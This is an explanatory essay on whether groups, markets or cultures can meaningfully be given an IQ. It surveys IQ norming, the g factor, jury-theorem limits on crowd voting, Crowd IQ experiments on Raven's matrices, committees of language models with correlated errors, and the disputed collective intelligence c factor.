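# Can a group, an economy or a culture be given an IQ?

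## What would it mean to give a group an IQ?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, whether its members work together or somebody only combines their separate answers. Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals for more than a century, mostly using small groups and narrow tasks. Some people now make a far bigger claim, that a market, a culture or humanity as a whole is already a mind much smarter than any person. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, wrote that "the real superintelligences already surround us: religions, corporations, markets and democracies" in the abstract of a Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025). According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks they have existed for thousands of years.

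Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the wider economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Some AI researchers now measure machines against human groups. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They chose that bar because it is high, which only makes sense if such a group is much more capable than any one expert.

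None of these statements includes a number, and the claim combines three questions that can have different answers. Can anyone score a group on a scale like the one for people, so that "smarter" has a definite meaning? Does doubling the number of people more than double the output? How much of what a group achieves depends on a few exceptional members? A group could score very high even if its last thousand members added almost nothing, or if one member accounted for nearly all of its score.

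### How psychologists make an IQ score

A test taker's raw score is usually the number of problems solved. Some tests need no comparison with other people. For example, a reading test might require a child to read a passage aloud within a set time and with few errors, and the child passes or fails regardless of how other children did. Most psychological tests work differently. As *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* explains, they compare a result with a reference population, and without that population the raw score has little meaning. Solving 31 problems out of 40 could be a brilliant result or a poor one, depending on how others did.

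So the test maker gives the test to a large sample that represents the population, ranks the raw scores, and works out what share of people fall below each one. The last step converts that share into a position on the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution, with the mean set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 · z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal curve has the same share of people below it as the test-taker outscored. Someone who outscores half the population gets 100. Outscoring 84% gives 115, 97.7% gives 130, and 99.9% gives about 146. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes the same procedure, which the widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale also follows. The web-based test ranks people within five-year age bands, so a 70-year-old and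 a 25-year-old with the same raw score can get different scaled scores.

The score therefore expresses a rank, and it depends on who is being ranked. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* simulated 24 million test takers and ranked them in age groups of about 11,000. Even in a group that size, the top scorer gets an IQ under 160, however many problems he or she solves. The score also changes when the population does. Raw scores rose during the twentieth century by roughly three IQ points a decade, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect. An answer sheet that scored 100 against one generation's norms would score about 85 against norms from fifty years later.

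A group's IQ can be scored against individual people or against other groups. Researchers use the first method to compute a Crowd IQ, the score of an answer sheet that combines many people's answers. A team with 130 on that scale did better than 97.7% of individuals. With the second method, the average team gets 100 by definition, even if it does better than every individual. "The IQ of a committee" could mean either score, and the two may be very different.

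### Why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the scale

You can say that one thing has twice as much of a quality as another only if the scale has a true zero, a point at which none of that quality is present. Macmillan's *1.3 Levels of Measurement*, part of a statistics textbook, illustrates this with speed. A car going 20 miles per hour is going twice as fast as one going 10, because a car at zero isn't moving. The textbook adds that most psychological variables lack a true zero.

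IQ has no true zero, so the ratio between two scores doesn't measure how many times smarter one person is than another. The test company Riot IQ warns its customers that a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70. The mean of 100 is a convention. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2. So it is meaningless to say, on an IQ scale, that an economy is a thousand times smarter than a person.

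Whether differences in IQ mean anything precise is more contested. Riot IQ treats the step from 80 to 90 as the same amount of intelligence as the step from 110 to 120. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, thinks psychologists have never justified this assumption. He notes that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who built the first intelligence scale, wrote that it "does not permit the measure of the intelligence". Although they thought it could serve as a measure for practical purposes, they called it "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined that phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

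Michell explains the phrase with an idea from Euclid. Enough copies of a shoe laid end to end will exceed the length of any room, so shoes and rooms differ in length only by an amount. Many things come in degrees without being like this. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it has better guards, but there need be no common unit for the two improvements. Michell has no direct evidence that Binet reasoned this way and infers it from the debates of the time, but his logical point doesn't depend on the history. The way IQ scores are produced gives that point some support. Their even spacing comes from the normal curve that the test maker chose, and the ranks alone would fit any other spacing just as well. The worry is worse for groups, since whatever a market has that a trader lacks may well be a different kind of thing.

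### The g factor, and why one number is enough for people

You could rank people by the sum of unrelated scores, such as chess rating and lung capacity. The ranking would be well defined, but it would be of very little use for predicting how someone will do at a third task. IQ is more useful because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, as the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Every correlation in his data on schoolchildren was positive. Performance in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even the weakest pair, music and telling musical pitches apart, correlated at 0.40.

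The pattern has held up. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century, some of them from researchers who had claimed to find no general ability. In every set, the scores correlated positively, and a single general component, called the g factor, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. The g factor is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation among the people tested. The remaining 60% or so comes from narrower talents, such as a good memory, from skill at the particular test, and from luck on the day, so a person can reason brilliantly and still be unable to remember a list.

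A single number is then useful for two reasons. First, a few results predict others. *High-performing teams* gives the example of a student with high marks in botany, who is also likely to do well in mathematics, music and languages. Second, the choice of tests matters surprisingly little. Deary and colleagues report that when a large sample takes two different and varied sets of tests, the g factors from the two sets correlate highly, so people rank in nearly the same order.

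The cause of g is unknown. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, while Godfrey Thomson showed early on that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Deary and colleagues reject the best-known criticism, Stephen Jay Gould's, that the statistical method produces a g factor whatever the data. The method could have failed to find one, so finding it was informative, and for the same reason nobody can assume that groups have one. Researchers would have to test many groups on many different tasks and check whether the groups that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Some have done this with small teams, and they disagree about whether the result, the c factor, is real. The check isn't possible for humanity as a whole, even in principle, because a correlation needs several cases and there is only one humanity.

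Evans and colleagues hold that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". If they are right, looking for one number is a mistake. Genewein and colleagues start from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Such an average always exists, whether for a person, a machine or a parliament. But it is a single number because it is defined that way, not because the data show a single factor, as they do for g, and the ranking of the same contestants could change with different weights. Genewein and colleagues don't apply the measure literally, but use it mainly to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees.

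### Crowds, teams, markets and cultures

The word "group" covers at least four things here, and it matters which of them a piece of evidence is about.

Members of a crowd answer separately and somebody combines their answers by a vote or an average, while members of a team talk and influence each other's thinking. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes the two by mechanism, aggregation in the crowd and coordinated effort in the team, and notes that researchers often confuse them. Both can take a test, though a team submits one joint set of answers instead of one per person.

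A market is harder to test. Its members buy and sell for their own reasons, and together they produce prices and a distribution of goods. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices summarise economic relations too complex for anyone to survey. A baker needs to know the price of flour, but can ignore the harvests, shipping contracts and fuel bills behind it. Nobody can give a market a set of test puzzles, so any score has to be based on the problems it happens to work on.

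In a culture, people learn from one another across generations. Evans and colleagues use Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for how knowledge accumulates without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. The members who contributed most may have died centuries ago. The obvious test of a culture would take five hundred years, because it would measure what its people can do at the end of that time that they couldn't do at the start.

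Real institutions mix the four categories. A company consists of teams, trades in a market and inherits most of its know-how from a culture. Belonging to any of these categories doesn't guarantee quality. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of the field, observes that crowds can behave intelligently or unintelligently.

### Steiner's task types

Whether adding people to a group helps depends heavily on the task. The abstract of psychologist Ivan Steiner's *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) lists the nature of the task first among the factors that determine what a group accomplishes. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) sets out Steiner's 1972 classification of tasks. Its best-studied types differ in how the members' individual performances combine.

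On an additive task the group's result is the sum of what the members do, as when people pull a weight together. A disjunctive task needs only one member to succeed. Solving a problem is the standard example, since the group can adopt the best answer that anyone proposes. A conjunctive task needs everyone to succeed: a roped party of climbers gets past an overhang only if every climber does, and it moves at the pace of the slowest. (Steiner also had a discretionary type, where the group decides for itself how to combine contributions.)

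The effect of size is easy to work out if the members are equally able and succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Members | Additive: weight pulled, at 100 kg each | Disjunctive: chance that someone solves the problem, at 50% each | Conjunctive: chance that all pass the overhang, at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 kg | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 200 kg | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 500 kg | 97% | 59% |
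| 20 | 2,000 kg | over 99.99% | 12% |

These figures are what Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call the group's potential, meaning what the same people would produce if they worked separately and somebody combined their results in the best way. Actual performance equals potential minus process losses plus process gains. The losses can be large. In brainstorming experiments, people talking in a group rarely produced as many ideas as the same number of people in separate rooms, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. On disjunctive tasks, the group also has to recognise the right answer when a member offers it. In a 1954 study, E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the correct solution when the pilot had it beforehand, compared with a third when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

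This makes "the group did better than its members" a weak finding. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine four people who together pull 105 kg when one alone pulls 100. The group outperforms the individual but wastes most of its members' combined strength.

In every case in the table, output grows at most in proportion to the number of people. For output to grow faster, a group needs process gains or a task that its members can divide so that each does the part they are best at, and the simple model leaves out both. In the disjunctive case, the group's potential equals that of its best member, so adding people helps only by raising the odds of including someone good.

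### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to be far beyond the human level. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes one of them, a speed superintelligence, as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage from the book in which a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

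The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds that together do far better than any existing mind or system across a wide range of very general fields. Whether humanity meets that threshold is disputed. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, which extra time or extra animals wouldn't obviously close.

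*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, compares the three forms on one small task, finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would finish only slightly sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. The guide gives no such figure for quality, because it isn't obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

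## What does a crowd score on an ordinary IQ test?

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices is an IQ test without words. Each puzzle shows a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test taker picks that piece from eight candidates. There are 60 puzzles in five sets of twelve, and they get harder within each set. The format suits crowds because anyone with completed answer sheets can fill in a new sheet with the most common answer to each puzzle, then look up its IQ in the ordinary manual.

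Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, scored crowds using the answer sheets of 138 British teenagers aged 15 to 17, a representative sample from the test's 2006 standardisation. The average teenager solved 36 puzzles and had an IQ of almost exactly 100. The researchers drew 300 random crowds of each size and averaged the crowds' scores. Crowd IQ rose quickly to about 115 at 14 members, higher than about 84% of individuals, even though the members never met. Adding another hundred members made very little difference.

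### Condorcet's jury theorem, and why crowds stop improving

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of his jury theorem. There are two options, everyone votes for exactly one, and the voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and free of any influence on each other. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance that a majority of n voters is right (for odd n) is

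P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. When p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the crowd grows. If p is below one half, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong.

An ordinary test contains puzzles of both kinds. Suppose a test has 60 puzzles, each with two possible answers, and is taken by people of identical ability who vote independently. Each person has a 90% chance of getting each of the 20 easy puzzles right, a 60% chance on each of the 30 medium ones, and a 40% chance on each of the 10 misleading ones. On average, one person gets 18 + 18 + 4 = 40 right. To convert scores to IQs, we can treat 40 right answers as an IQ of 100 and 5.5 puzzles as one standard deviation, which is about what the British teenagers had.

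| Voters | Easy puzzle | Medium puzzle | Misleading puzzle | Expected score out of 60 | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 97% | 65% | 35% | 42.4 | 107 |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 75% | 25% | 45.1 | 114 |
| 101 | practically 100% | 98% | 2% | 49.6 | 126 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 127 |

Eleven people voting together solve two more easy puzzles than one person does and between four and five more medium ones, but one or two fewer misleading ones. An infinite crowd scores only 50, because it fails every misleading puzzle. On these norms, about one person in 29 scores higher.

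The crowd's score has a ceiling because the puzzles vary in difficulty. If all 60 were equally hard and everyone had a two-thirds chance on each, one person would still expect to solve 40, but 101 voters would solve nearly all 60. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general theorem that an infinite crowd's error rate equals the probability of meeting a situation in which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the original example, where difficulty varies, this is true of 10 of the 60 puzzles.

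Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, found a similar pattern when they asked people whether two photographs showed the same face. Combining answers helped most on pairs that about 70% of people got right alone. Easier pairs left little room for improvement, and on pairs that about 50% got right, the combined answer was still close to chance.

Raven's puzzles have eight options, so the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. If 30% of people solve a puzzle and the rest scatter evenly over the seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10% and the crowd is right. If 40% make the same tempting mistake, the crowd is wrong however large it gets. This may have happened in the British data. Among teenagers with IQs between 80 and 90, very large crowds did worse than smaller ones, and Bachrach and colleagues suspect that popular wrong answers to the difficult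 puzzles got more votes than the correct ones.

### The crowd against its best member

Large crowds beat their average member, but in the full sample of teenagers their vote consistently scored below their smartest member. This is mostly because crowd IQ levels off as a crowd grows, while the chance of including somebody exceptional keeps rising. On a normal curve, the smartest of 14 random people has an IQ of about 125 on average, ten points higher than the crowd of 14 scored.

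The result reverses when the members are of similar ability. Bachrach and colleagues also drew crowds of teenagers from within a single narrow IQ range (80 to 90, 95 to 105 or 110 to 120). In all three ranges, the crowd scored far above its smartest member, and its lead generally grew with its size. No member of such a crowd is far enough ahead of the others to beat the vote, and the vote can correct many of the members' mistakes because they still make different ones.

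This matters for real committees, whose members have often passed the same exams or interviews. It also matters that finding the best member of a mixed crowd requires a test, and if you have already scored everyone against the answer key you don't need the crowd. A vote works without knowing who is good. (Groups that discuss their answers sometimes beat their best member too, but through a different mechanism.)

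### Weighted votes and "contextual IQ"

A simple vote gives the same weight to a person who has failed all the other puzzles as to one who has solved them all. Bachrach and colleagues tried to correct this with a statistical model that isn't given the answer key. It assumes that each person knows the answer to any puzzle with some probability g and otherwise guesses at random among the eight options, so the chance of a right answer is g + (1 − g)/8. The model estimates everyone's g and the right answers together. People who often choose answers the model rates as probably correct get a higher g, so their votes count for more, which in turn changes the ratings.

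In the full sample, the model consistently beat the simple vote. The simple vote did better in the 80 to 90 and 110 to 120 groups, perhaps because they contained no outstanding people for the model to find. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (2012) tested a similar model on the 60 puzzles of Raven's matrices. Using 120 people's answers, the model inferred the correct answers to 46 puzzles. It missed the other 14, so weighting doesn't remove the ceiling.

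It is natural to ask how much each member contributes. Bachrach and colleagues answer with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of joint work. Line up all 138 people in a random order, let them join the crowd one at a time, and record how much the Crowd IQ changes when a given person joins. The average change over all possible orders is that person's "contextual IQ":

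φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(those ahead of i, plus i) − v(those ahead of i)], summed over all n! orders

where v is the Crowd IQ of a set of people. There are far too many orders to try them all, so the researchers sampled.

People with a higher IQ tended to have a higher contextual IQ, but the two were only loosely related. Among people with an IQ of 105, contextual IQ ranged from very high to negative. Besides ability, it depends on whether a person is right where the others are divided. Under a simple vote, one more voter can change an answer only by making or breaking a tie, so a clever person who solves the same puzzles as everyone else adds nothing.

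The size of a person's contextual IQ depends on an arbitrary zero. The shares add up to the whole score only if a crowd with no members counts as IQ 0, so whoever comes first in the line gets credit for about 100 points, and everyone else shares the remaining 15 or 20. This doesn't change the ranking, because everyone comes first equally often. A negative contextual IQ is a stronger result than it looks, because the person must lower the scores of the crowds they join later in the line by enough to cancel the credit they get for coming first.

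### Why one crowd scored 145 and another 115

In a second *Crowd IQ* paper (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012), the same five researchers posted 36 Raven's puzzles as separate jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The 175 workers solved an average of about four puzzles each. An answer sheet with one worker's answer per puzzle scored 122. Using the majority vote from twelve answers per puzzle raised the score to 145, which roughly one person in a thousand exceeds.

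That is 30 points above the teenagers, with a slightly smaller crowd. Voting added 23 points, compared with about 15 for the teenagers, so most of the gap was there before any voting. The workers behind these scores had excellent reputations on the site, and they could decline a puzzle after seeing it, whereas a normal test taker has to attempt everything. The researchers also skipped the two easiest sets, as examiners commonly do with able adults.

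Small changes in the working conditions moved the score a great deal:

- When the instructions threatened to reject wrong answers, which would hurt a worker's reputation, the score with one answer per puzzle went from 119 to 138. The job also took almost 50% longer.
- Raising the pay from one cent to five cents per puzzle improved the score, but ten or twenty cents lowered it again, possibly because the higher pay attracted careless workers.
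- Two answers per puzzle were no better than one, because two people who disagree produce a tie. With a coin toss to break it, the chance of being right is p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p), which is just p.
- Starting with two answers and asking more people only when they disagreed gave a score of 136 for an average of 2.9 answers per puzzle. A fixed three answers gave 128.

A person's IQ is supposed to be fairly stable, but a Crowd IQ can rise by 19 points because of a sentence in the instructions. The score therefore depends on the whole setup, including the pay, the rules and the method of counting, as much as on the people.

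In *The collective intelligence of random small crowds* (2019), Vercammen, Ji and Burgman repeated the main part of the experiment with 221 workers and about 8,100 answers. The *Crowd IQ* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists this as the only replication on record and as a success. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment. One answer per puzzle gave an average IQ, and six answers gave about 115. With 20 answers, the 90% confidence interval ran from 114 to 132.

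Several things could explain the lower scores. Vercammen and colleagues used all 60 puzzles, and workers who faced no penalty got some of the easy ones wrong. They also used an older version of the test that doesn't separate high scorers well. On its norms, an 18-year-old who solves 56 of the 60 puzzles has an IQ of only 110, which leaves four puzzles to distinguish between everyone above that.

Fifty of the workers completed the whole test, with IQs from 69 to 135, so crowds could be compared with their own members. The vote reliably beat the average member only in groups of more than six, and it never reliably beat the best member at any size up to 24. The abstract describes the crowds as equal to their best member, but a failure to detect a difference among 50 people is weak evidence that there is none. Vercammen and colleagues also cite the British study as having found that crowds beat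 their best member. That was true only of the crowds of similar people, and a group with IQs from 69 to 135 is very mixed, so the two studies agree better than Vercammen and colleagues suggest.

### The swarm experiment

In all these experiments the members worked alone. *Swarm Intelligence Amplifies the IQ of Collaborating Teams* (Willcox and Rosenberg, 2019) reports an experiment in which members could influence each other without talking. Five teams of six to ten Mechanical Turk workers first answered Raven's puzzles individually. They then answered as a "swarm", in which each member used an on-screen magnet to pull a shared puck towards one of five answers. Everyone could see the puck move, so members could give up on a losing answer or hold out for a favourite.

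The average individual got 53.7% right, a vote among the team's members got 56.7%, and the swarm got 76.7%. The paper converts these scores to IQs of 100, 102 and 114.

This is weak evidence for a 14-point gain. The test had six puzzles, so five teams gave 30 answers in all. The percentages correspond to 17 right answers by vote and 23 by swarm, a difference of six. The IQ scale was based on the 41 workers who completed the individual test, not on published norms, and one puzzle is worth about ten points on that scale.

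The comparison may also favour the swarm. Tied votes counted as wrong, whereas the Mechanical Turk studies broke ties at random. A swarm that failed to settle on an answer within a minute also counted as wrong. The teams used the software after everyone had tried the test alone, and a second attempt may help by itself. Both authors worked for Unanimous AI, the company that sells the software. Letting people react to each other could well improve on a vote, but finding out by how much would take a longer test and independent researchers.

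### Individual norms and one kind of puzzle

All the Raven's scores above rank crowds against individuals, not against other crowds. The norms are also meant for one person who works through the whole test in order and learns from the easier puzzles. No worker in the first Mechanical Turk study had to do that, and Vercammen and colleagues call their comparison with published norms tentative for the same reason.

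Kosinski and colleagues point out that very few studies had checked whether a crowd's score predicts performance on other tasks, as a person's does, which is also the question behind the c factor. Raven's puzzles are also an unusual sort of work because they require no prior knowledge and can't sensibly be split between people. Much of what a company or an economy does well depends on specialists with different knowledge, which a vote on these puzzles can't measure.

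The highest score a crowd can reach also depends on the test. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) used published answers to a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for the person's state of mind. The average person got 71% right. A statistical model gave voting crowds of 5 to 90 people a 99.8% chance of being right on a typical photograph. On a newer version with more varied faces, the figures were 62% and 96%. The most popular answer was nearly always the official one, so voting rarely produced a wrong answer. That may be partly because the official answers on such a test also depend on human judgement.

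### Crowds of language models

Akben and colleagues ran the same vote with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. A single run scored 90% on the first test and 83% on the second, well above the average person. But crowds of repeated runs did worse than human crowds on both tests, and they hardly improved with size, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the runs make.

Using different models helps less than you might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether the second followed from the first. He estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

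effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. It was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many models with that correlation join the panel, it can never be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6. (In the 60-puzzle example r is about 0.145, because everyone finds the same puzzles hard, and the limit is about seven.) The panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and there too, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* shows, shared errors leave a failure rate that a larger committee can't remove.

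On the same questions, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes. Humans seem to make more varied mistakes, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Weighting the models by accuracy barely helped Kohli's panel. It worked better in Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which collected probability forecasts from 15 models. Douven fitted the weights on older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The weighted forecast was more accurate than any individual model or simple average. Weighting may have helped more here because a probability carries more information than a vote.

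Variety also matters when models discuss a question. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that trios of different models gained from discussion while trios of copies didn't. Variety has a milder effect when people's answers are combined. In one of the face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock, a single person was right 80% of the time. Combining three attempts by the same person raised this to 84%, and combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5%.

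## Do groups have a general ability, as individuals do?

A single number is useful for individuals because their scores on different tests correlate, and the g factor summarises that correlation. Psychologists have disagreed since 2010 about whether the same is true of small teams.

To find out, researchers give many groups the same set of tasks and run a factor analysis, the method that produces g for individuals. They then look at how much of the variance, meaning the differences between groups, the first factor captures. If all the tasks correlate equally, its share is

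share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

where k is the number of tasks and r is the correlation. Five unrelated tasks give a share of 20%, because each task accounts for a fifth of the variance. A correlation of 0.28 gives 42%. The share reaches 100% only if the tasks correlate perfectly.

The resulting c factor compares groups with each other, so it can't show whether groups outperform individuals. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats that question as a separate line of research, on "synergy". The team with the highest c in a sample could still do worse than its best member would alone.

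### The 2010 experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, ran this test on 699 people in 192 groups. In Study 1, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Members first took an intelligence test individually. Each group then solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and did a typing task. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer to test whether c predicted performance on a new task.

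All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50, with an average of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. By the researchers' calculation, a factor needed about 28% to stand out from chance. A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. Its members' average intelligence correlated with c at only 0.19, and its smartest member's intelligence at 0.27. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

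Study 2 used 152 groups of two to five people and a broader set of tasks. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. This time the new task was an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did it alone (r = 0.33), but for groups, c was a significant predictor and the members' average intelligence wasn't.

With the two studies combined, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the smartest member. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that c has in common with each measure, about 2% and 4%. If that is right, choosing more intelligent members does very little to raise a group's general ability.

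### Weak loadings and low effort

The factor explains 43% of the variance in scores on average across the five tasks, but the share differs widely from task to task. Each task's share is the square of its correlation with c in Study 1.

| Task | Correlation with c | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral judgement | 0.42 | 18% |
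| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

Even these figures are inflated, because each task is part of the c score it is correlated with. The "general" ability in Study 1 was mostly skill at puzzles and typing. Typing alone had a correlation of 0.44 with the checkers result, not far below the 0.52 for c.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six published samples. They found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks, and they thought that two artefacts might have inflated even that.

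Low effort is one thing that can make unrelated tasks correlate, because a group that doesn't try will do badly at all of them. Even if only one group in ten barely tries, and scores two standard deviations lower than the others on every task, tasks with no other connection will correlate at about 0.26, which is nearly as high as the correlation in Study 1.

The other is that the data are nested, because the same people bring their own abilities to every task their group does. *High-performing teams* describes simulations in which Crede and Howardson accounted for individual ability and found no common variance left for a c factor to explain.

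Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, reject all of these criticisms except the call for better measures. They think their critics misread the link between the factor and the tasks, and that the data don't support the idea that effort or members' abilities inflated the correlations. The 2010 experiments give their view on effort some support, since the groups' motivation didn't predict c.

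The reply's argument about the weak loadings is also reasonable. Some statisticians want a factor to explain, on average, at least half the variance of its tasks, leaving aside whatever is specific to each task. A 2021 review by some of the researchers behind *High-performing teams* put the figure for the c factor at about 30%. But they also gave 85 students a short, established IQ test, and its g factor explained 30% as well, so rejecting c on this ground alone would mean rejecting g in that sample too.

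### Is c just the members' IQ?

In three studies in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta gave groups tests much closer to ordinary IQ tests. They also found one general factor, but concluded that it was the members' own g. *High-performing teams* reports that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. The corresponding figure from 2010 was about 2%.

Neither chance nor imprecise tests can explain such a gap. With 192 groups, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.15 goes up to about 0.29, or 8% of the variance. A total score on five tasks that correlate with one another at 0.28 has a reliability of about 0.66. So if members' IQ completely determined a team's ability, IQ and the team's score would still correlate at about 0.8, or perhaps 0.7 with a mediocre IQ test.

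The choice of tasks is a better explanation. *High-performing teams* reports a study in which 85 Australian university students took an IQ test individually and worked in 29 groups on vocabulary, Raven's puzzles, brainstorming and questions about a short film. The members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on Raven's puzzles, but at only 0.24 with its total score. Clever members help a great deal when the group's task is itself an IQ test and seem to help less on other tasks, though 29 groups is too few to say by how much.

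Each side's tasks favour its conclusion. When one clever member can solve a puzzle for everyone, which Steiner called a disjunctive task, the group's score should reflect its members' IQ. Brainstorming or planning a shopping trip leaves more room for other influences, including noise. *High-performing teams* objects that almost none of the tasks in the standard c battery come from validated intelligence tests. It adds that individuals could do all of them alone, so it is unclear what makes them tests of a group. The second objection also applies to giving a group Raven's puzzles. Neither side has relied on tasks that need several people.

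Members' IQ also looks unimportant in many of these experiments for a statistical reason. Most of them assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups' average IQs similar. Individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, but the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or about 8.7, so about two thirds of such groups would average between 91 and 109. When groups differ so little in ability, differences in how they work together have more influence on the ranking. The experiments therefore don't show that a company would do equally well hiring people who average 100 or 130.

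### Who finds a c factor

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of supporting evidence, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. The original result, which came from 192 groups, is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke.

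However, *High-performing teams* notes that all 22 studies came from the same research programme, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out published studies by other researchers, most of which disagreed. The 2021 review searched more widely and found 19 samples, seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the c factor failed at least partly, while all those involving her group succeeded.

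Small samples are part of the reason. Only about a fifth of the 19 samples were large enough to reliably detect a typical correlation between c and a later task, so some failures were to be expected. But her group often used small samples too, and its studies didn't fail. Differences in the tasks probably matter more. Barlow summarises one of the independent failures in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*. Groups working online brainstormed ideas for attracting tourists, chose between college applicants, planned a shopping trip and ran a simulated candy factory. Results in the candy factory correlated with the other three at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. With so few tasks and such low correlations, there was no common pattern for a general factor to summarise.

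*High-performing teams* cites, as an example of the mixed evidence, a later comparison of 21 experiments that could explain some of the conflict. Groups showed one general factor across well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but not across ill-structured ones that involved creativity, planning or conflicts of interest. If this pattern holds, a group's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how well it would plan a strategy or negotiate, which is what people usually want to know about a committee.

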